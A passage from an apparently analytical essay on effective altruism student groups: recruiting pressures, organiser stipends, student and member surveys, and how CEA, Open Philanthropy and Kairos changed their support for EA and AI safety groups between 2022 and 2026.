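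Another paid organiser had the opposite experience. Before the funding, running the group had felt like a guilty distraction from more important things, and afterwards this organiser at least doubled the time they spent on it. So funding may lead some students to do more work but not others. One commenter argued that if organisers expect more funding for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general, some will gradually come to believe in what they are promoting, without noticing why. A student from another university felt sure they could get money from CEA by lying that they prioritised AI safety or other existential risks, but wasn't willing to. The student never tested this, but believing it is enough to put an organiser under the pressure the commenter described.

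### Whether AI safety should recruit separately

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found EA, replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were especially exposed to this pressure because it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement. Global health and animal welfare had always had movements outside EA, but AI safety had developed largely within it, and he worried that AI safety would "end up eating EA".

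One reader objected that many people, including the reader, had come to prioritise AI safety by applying EA's principles, and that it would be wrong to push them out for reaching that conclusion. Another feared that separate groups would further reduce intellectual diversity, since people with different priorities would stop meeting. In reply, someone predicted that a decent proportion of AI safety people would still come to EA conferences. Someone else wondered why AI safety had to be a movement at all, when most global health work isn't. In September 2023, Barnes still called the matter an open question in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. In *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, an organiser reports that at universities with both kinds of group, the AI safety groups got higher engagement.

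Separating AI safety groups from EA groups would directly address one complaint. A commenter summarised Banerjee's main criticism as that groups claim to help students find their own answers, then steer them towards approved ones. A group that calls itself an AI safety group makes no such claim, and students who attend know its aim. One reader asked whether it was bad for AI to dominate EA if AI is where people can do the most good. It might not be, but a student invited to think about an open question would still have reason to feel misled. However, a separate AI safety group could still hold the same retreats and recruit people who can't say why they agree.

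### CEA's reply and reports from other universities

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied in a personal capacity. She said the team had been tracking these problems for a while and that Banerjee was not alone. The team already interviewed organisers and put counterarguments to them. Roughly the most common reason it turned groups down was that the organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments for them, which suggests the problem was common among people who wanted to run groups. McCurdy acknowledged that some of these organisers got through, and that the team sometimes knowingly admitted students who were still learning. The team had three members that summer, according to CEA (2023).

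McCurdy apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's events, but defended retreats. She had often felt out of place at her first few but was glad she went, partly because she had another community that could challenge what she had heard. CEA had stopped giving stipends by default and was considering ending them. Organisers now had to ask for the money, and CEA held back part of it until the end of the semester. McCurdy had valued being paid as a student because it replaced several part-time jobs. She turned the money down in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. A colleague said that CEA might add survey results and material on groupthink to the course, but thought much of the trouble came from how people treated each other and that a new reading list wouldn't fix it.

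One commenter asked which groups Banerjee had talked to, and suggested that "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a more accurate title. The student who had refused to lie for funding described an almost identical experience elsewhere. They had helped to restart an EA club, then left because the other members wouldn't engage with criticisms of AI safety and the club had come to feel like an AI safety club. Another commenter had sat in on introductory seminars at Ivy League universities and seen what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation of the arguments.

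An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of the problems. That group paid nobody and spent its grant money on things like an AI governance hackathon. It helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier, whether or not they considered themselves EAs. But it ran no introductory fellowship, so its experience is weak evidence about groups that do. All of these people chose to reply to a post about what was wrong with student groups, and none of them could say how common the problems were across student groups.

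## What surveys measured and what organisations changed

Surveys can reach students who would never comment on a forum post. In May 2022, the month of Hawking's post, researchers published the results of an online survey of students at New York University (NYU). They aimed for a roughly representative sample and used answers from 938 of the 1,045 students who took part. Of these, 40.7% said they had heard of EA, but many of them only recognised the words "effective altruism". The researchers then asked for an explanation of EA, and only 7.4% of the whole sample clearly knew what it was.

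Later in the survey, everyone read a one-page introduction to EA. A quarter agreed with it fairly strongly. The researchers classed 8.8% of students as extremely sympathetic because they agreed, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on two traits that seem to predict involvement in EA. Only 14.5% of this group had already known what EA was. So about 7.5% of students, or 3,800 people at NYU, would probably have liked EA's basic ideas but didn't know about them.

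This is good evidence that EA had not reached most of the students who might like it, but it is hardly any evidence about whether outreach put off the students it did reach. Only 1.9% of the sample, about 18 people, had been to an EA event at the university, and eight had clearly taken part in the group or its fellowship. If half of those eight had hated it, the percentages above would barely change. Among students who already knew what EA was, 75.4% agreed with the introduction and only eight disagreed, but they were rating a page of principles rather than the group. Hawking's friend who liked the ideas but never joined would probably have counted as a supporter.

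The researchers said they had not designed the survey to find out whether outreach was off-putting. They also acknowledged that some initially sceptical people might be especially valuable, and that the survey's measure of sympathy could miss them. It might well have missed Hawking's Alice.

Students' enthusiasm for EA was much greater than their willingness to act on it. In the survey, 62.8% said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to effective charities, which the researchers thought completely implausible. While 27% wanted a newsletter, only 22 students clicked on the link, and at most two signed up. One reader estimated that EA had already reached about an eighth of its potential recruits at the top 40 English-speaking universities if 5% of the most sympathetic students would take major action, and most of them if fewer than 1% would. A group that loses someone like Alice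 can probably find another if the share is 5%, but would find it much harder to replace her if it is below 1%.

Students also read a short text about existential risk, which mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction this century. Afterwards, 51.3% put the chance at 10% or more, but nearly half of these did not consider reducing it a global priority. Some may have been repeating a number close to the one they had just read. A facilitator could easily mistake a student's estimate of 15% for agreement with the whole argument.

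### Later surveys

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of EA but only 1–2% really had. In the same survey, 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Among people who knew of EA, 20–28% felt negative about it, while only 7% of those who didn't know of it reacted negatively to a short description.

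The comparison is weak evidence that contact with EA puts people off, because the description was friendly and people who had heard of FTX rated EA noticeably lower than people who hadn't. It also depends on only about 60 to 110 people, or 1–2% of the sample. Most American adults have had no contact with a university EA group, so even a reliable difference would be little help in judging how these groups recruit.

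The EA Survey covers people already in the movement. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, around 40% fewer than in 2022 by one reader's count. Undergraduates made up 9.4% of respondents, down from 17.7% in 2020. Student groups may have recruited fewer people or lost more, or students may have become less willing to fill in the survey.

The survey team could match some people's answers across years. Of those who had called themselves left-wing in 2022, 77% did not reappear in the 2024 data, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 85% of the centre-right. A missing person may have skipped the survey or used a different email address, so these are not dropout rates. The centre-right group also had only 61 people. Testing Hawking's argument would take roughly the same comparison, but with people grouped by scepticism instead of politics.

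None of these figures shows whether sceptics leave student groups faster than other people. They also don't show how many students came to prioritise AI after joining, as Banerjee did, and how many were already worried about it when they arrived.

### What CEA and Open Philanthropy changed

The organisations that paid for student groups changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025. Their stated reasons mostly concerned money and staff time.

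| Date | Change | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | CEA closes its programme for top universities and sends paid organisers to Open Philanthropy | It was trying to serve three kinds of group at once |
| Late 2023 | CEA merges its accelerator into a general mentoring programme and suspends guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups | Lower overheads, and better uses for the money |
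| August 2024 | CEA's support for AI safety groups becomes a separate organisation, Kairos | CEA wants to focus on groups with no fixed cause |
| End of 2024 | Open Philanthropy passes EA groups to CEA, and drops stipends for part-time undergraduates in AI safety groups | It was making grants in more areas than before |
| July 2025 | Open Philanthropy passes most AI safety groups to Kairos | Organisers benefit from more active support |

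CEA closed its programme for top universities in the same year as Hawking's post, but apparently not in response to it. The announcement does not mention Hawking, and much of its evidence came from surveys of organisers in January 2022. Full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had given CEA's services an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for help from other people. CEA also worried that it was discouraging others from experimenting, and said the change was "not a signal about impact".

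The organisation that supported the student groups admitted that demand for basic services at these universities had more than tripled in a year, which left its staff little time to reflect or change course. This does fit Hawking's account. Hawking had worried that fast-growing groups would have too few people who remembered earlier mistakes, and the organisation was evidently under similar strain.

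The accelerator's minimum of 25 hours' engagement wasn't a response to Hawking's post either, since commenters on the post were already arguing about it. Suspending stipends is close to what Banerjee had asked for in 2023, when CEA was already considering it. But CEA said it did so because the money could have more impact elsewhere, and did not mention the effect of pay on students' beliefs. Nothing in these records connects any of the changes in the table to Hawking's post.

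Advice to organisers moved towards Hawking's position. At an EA conference in early 2023, a speaker with almost seven years' experience of university groups gave a talk about how they go wrong. In the talk, Skeptical Serena asks whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of charity, and Zealous Zack tells her that 20-year studies prove it works. When she objects again, he is already talking to someone else. The group ends up with members like Agreeable Allen and Easily Persuadable Ellie. This is almost exactly the selection effect Hawking described, though the speaker acknowledged drawing on anecdotes.

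The talk also warned against the opposite fault. Overly Open Otis lets the group spend time on any cause a member cares about, so newcomers can't tell what EA stands for. Exclusionary Enid dismisses a student who wants to work on war between great powers and, because he disagrees with people she admires, privately decides that he reasons badly. The speaker later thought they had worried too much about these risks and become too lukewarm about student groups as a result.

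### Targets return

CEA soon set targets for highly engaged members again. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues, 2024) described extra support for groups at ten leading universities, including Columbia. By 2026–27, each group was to produce at least eight new highly engaged people a year who were taking significant action, and to have at least 50 students finish an introductory fellowship.

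According to one footnote, organisers had been "overly zealous" in the past, but groups were now "pretty far from that world". According to another, organisers should not naively optimise for the goals. These warnings are sensible, but they only help if students hear them along with the number, and Hawking's complaint was that students tend to hear the number alone. The plan also called for at least two of the groups to set an example in both community building and good epistemics, but it didn't explain how anyone would judge the epistemics.

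In February 2026, CEA reported that the number of highly engaged members at the pilot groups had risen from 36 in 2024 to 84 in 2025. Introductory events at those groups drew 638 people in 2025, and 235 people finished an introductory fellowship. So at least 400 people came to an event that year and didn't finish a fellowship. Most of them were probably busy or not very interested, but any students like Alice would be among them, and the report has no figures on why people stopped coming.

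### Separate groups for AI safety

Zach Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive in 2024, called its approach "principles-first". He wrote that "EA is not AI safety", and that EA's value lies in asking how best to help others and offering tools to answer that question. CEA had piloted support for AI safety groups because of demand, but gave its principles-first approach as a reason for making Kairos independent. This resembles the separation MacAskill suggested in 2023.

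Some organisers had already considered turning their EA groups into AI safety groups. One person objected that a community was the wrong model for AI safety. Anthropic and Redwood Research, which employed safety researchers, had recently had about 100 applicants for each technical job. The objector argued that under 1% of a group's members would get such work, that organisers would therefore spend most of their time on people who couldn't contribute, and that it would be better to build a recruiting pipeline for the few who could.

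A commenter replied that the odds looked so bad partly because the job advertisements listed few firm requirements. General AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and Georgia Tech's EA group already had more than 35 people in a course on AI safety. The commenter seems right that such groups can survive. But the case for a pipeline also assumes that effort spent on people who don't get a job in AI safety is wasted. Some of them will go into government or ordinary software work, where Hawking thought a friendly person who had seriously considered the ideas could be very useful.

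Kairos now provides much of the support for these groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a single programme to replace Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety organisers and Kairos's own mentoring. Pathfinder pays for things like speakers, computing and pizza, and aims to prepare organisers and their members for careers in the field. It grew from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, according to Kairos (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Kairos $50 million for two years, though this covers much more than student groups.

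Kairos openly wants people to work on AI safety, and it judges its success largely by participants' careers. It identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It also thinks the most promising participants now start having an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. Some are dropping out of university to do so. Short timelines make this speed valuable, but it leaves students very little time to come across a good objection before making a decision that is hard to reverse. Kairos did not say whether the groups it supports teach the main objections to the case for AI risk.

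Two of Kairos's projects resemble practices that Hawking and Banerjee criticised. One is Talent Commons, a database it is building so that organisations can share information about participants and job applicants. Unlike the contact records Hawking disliked, it is supposed to rest on consent, and people can see their whole profile, add to it or opt out. The other is short in-person workshops, which Kairos thinks are the best way to get people who have already heard about AI safety to switch to working on it full-time. Banerjee distrusted retreats because he also thought they were powerful, but people who already know of the ideas before a workshop have at least had a chance to look up the counterarguments.

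Groups may now have less persuading to do. Kairos's research training programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said that recent events had prompted their interest, such as the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. SPAR expected to accept well over 500 people, or around one in twelve. Application reviewers may therefore have more influence over the field's make-up than the people who run freshers' fair stalls.

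### Campus recruiting in 2026

34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 student report from the University of Pennsylvania, describes an EA club starting over. Penn was one of CEA's ten pilot universities, but when Hazem Hassan, now the club's president, joined its online chat, he found nobody there. The previous organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". A recruiter for AI safety might count those departures as a success, even though they left Penn without an EA group.

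At the first meeting, Hassan served pizza and talked about charity. Training one guide dog for a blind American cost around $40,000 in 2013, and the same money could have prevented about 2,000 people in Africa from going blind. EA groups used much the same introduction a decade ago. Hassan himself has become so worried about AI that he is considering a career in AI safety. He told the magazine that EA justifies running a club as a way to multiply his impact by convincing others, though he also hopes it will be fun.

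Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, received grants and mentors from CEA and found the mentors "proselytize–y". The club's official purpose was to introduce students to ideas, but she found this hard to do without implying that they should choose careers based on those ideas. She quit because she disliked how "instrumental" she felt. Hawking was mostly concerned with how recruiting feels to newcomers, but Lin was one of the people doing the recruiting.

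Some recruiting now begins before university. Samuel Ratnam attended Non-Trivial, a programme for high school students, and said its worksheets feel as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He came away "AI safety–pilled", returned as a facilitator and tried to do the same for others. Hawking imagined Bob going from recruit to recruiter in the same way. Ratnam now does alignment research, so his criticism comes from someone who stayed in the field.

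The magazine also interviewed a woman who had pulled back from EA after the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme that introduced high school students to EA and AI risk. Three men there challenged her feminist views. On the last night, an instructor took her aside at a party to argue that biology might explain why men do better in EA, and she ended up in tears. Facilitators lost Hawking's Alice by not engaging with her objections, but this student got far more argument than she wanted, so encouraging more debate would not have kept her.

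### Growth and truth-seeking

In March 2025, CEA made growth the "cornerstone" of its strategy, in what it called the first concerted effort to grow EA since the FTX fraud. It said it would not pursue growth at all costs. According to CEA, the head of its groups team, who had once been more sceptical about growth, asked organisers not to overhaul their groups in response to the announcement. CEA also conceded in a reply that it might give growth too much weight, because growth was easier for it to work on than its other goals.

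CEA aimed for 7.5–10% growth in 2025 and achieved 20–25%. It has also tried to protect quality, for instance by holding off on advertising its jobs board, which it didn't think was ready. One of its new ideas is a four-day intensive bootcamp as an alternative to the usual eight-week course, though Banerjee's objection to retreats could apply to it too.

In May 2026, hbesceli argued in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that this focus on growth was making EA more ideological. hbesceli had managed CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, judging them mainly by whether members later got jobs that looked impactful, and in retrospect thought this was a mistake. Organisers often gave members career advice while their own funding depended on what those members decided, which was a reason to be wary of the advice.

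This is some of the best evidence for Hawking's claim about incentives, because it comes from the person who set those incentives. It doesn't show how organisers responded, which hbesceli said was hard to tell. In the same post, hbesceli also argued that people who share EA's principles but not its usual conclusions gradually drift away, because others see them as less committed and as weaker job candidates. This is the selection effect Hawking described, and hbesceli had no figures for it either.

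Jessica McCurdy, who now leads CEA's work on growth, replied that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She wanted metrics because they show whether people are acting, though she accepted that any metric can distort behaviour. She also asked for any evidence that CEA was damaging the community, which is a fair request, though people who have quietly left are unlikely to answer it.

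Other commenters disputed how open the question should be. Tristan Katz compared community builders to science teachers, who explain what scientists have found while encouraging students to question it, and saw no problem with EA funnelling people into AI safety careers. When someone asked whether EA's answers were as certain as cell biology, Katz suggested economics or conservation biology as a better comparison. Another commenter thought the classic arguments for AI catastrophe fell well short of that standard, since many economists reject them. Arden Koehler thought that if powerful AI is coming soon, people have less time to debate and more need to act.

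One commenter cited the 2024 EA Survey, in which overall satisfaction with the community was stable but people who had joined earlier were less satisfied. Another replied that CEA's growth strategy was too recent to have affected those results.

Richard Ngo thought it very plausible that the rest of EA would mainly become a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Another commenter objected that Anthropic accounts for a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends. A third considered typical views at Anthropic "far too reckless". If that is right, a student who takes a job there could be making AI more dangerous, while the group that recruited them counts the job as a success.
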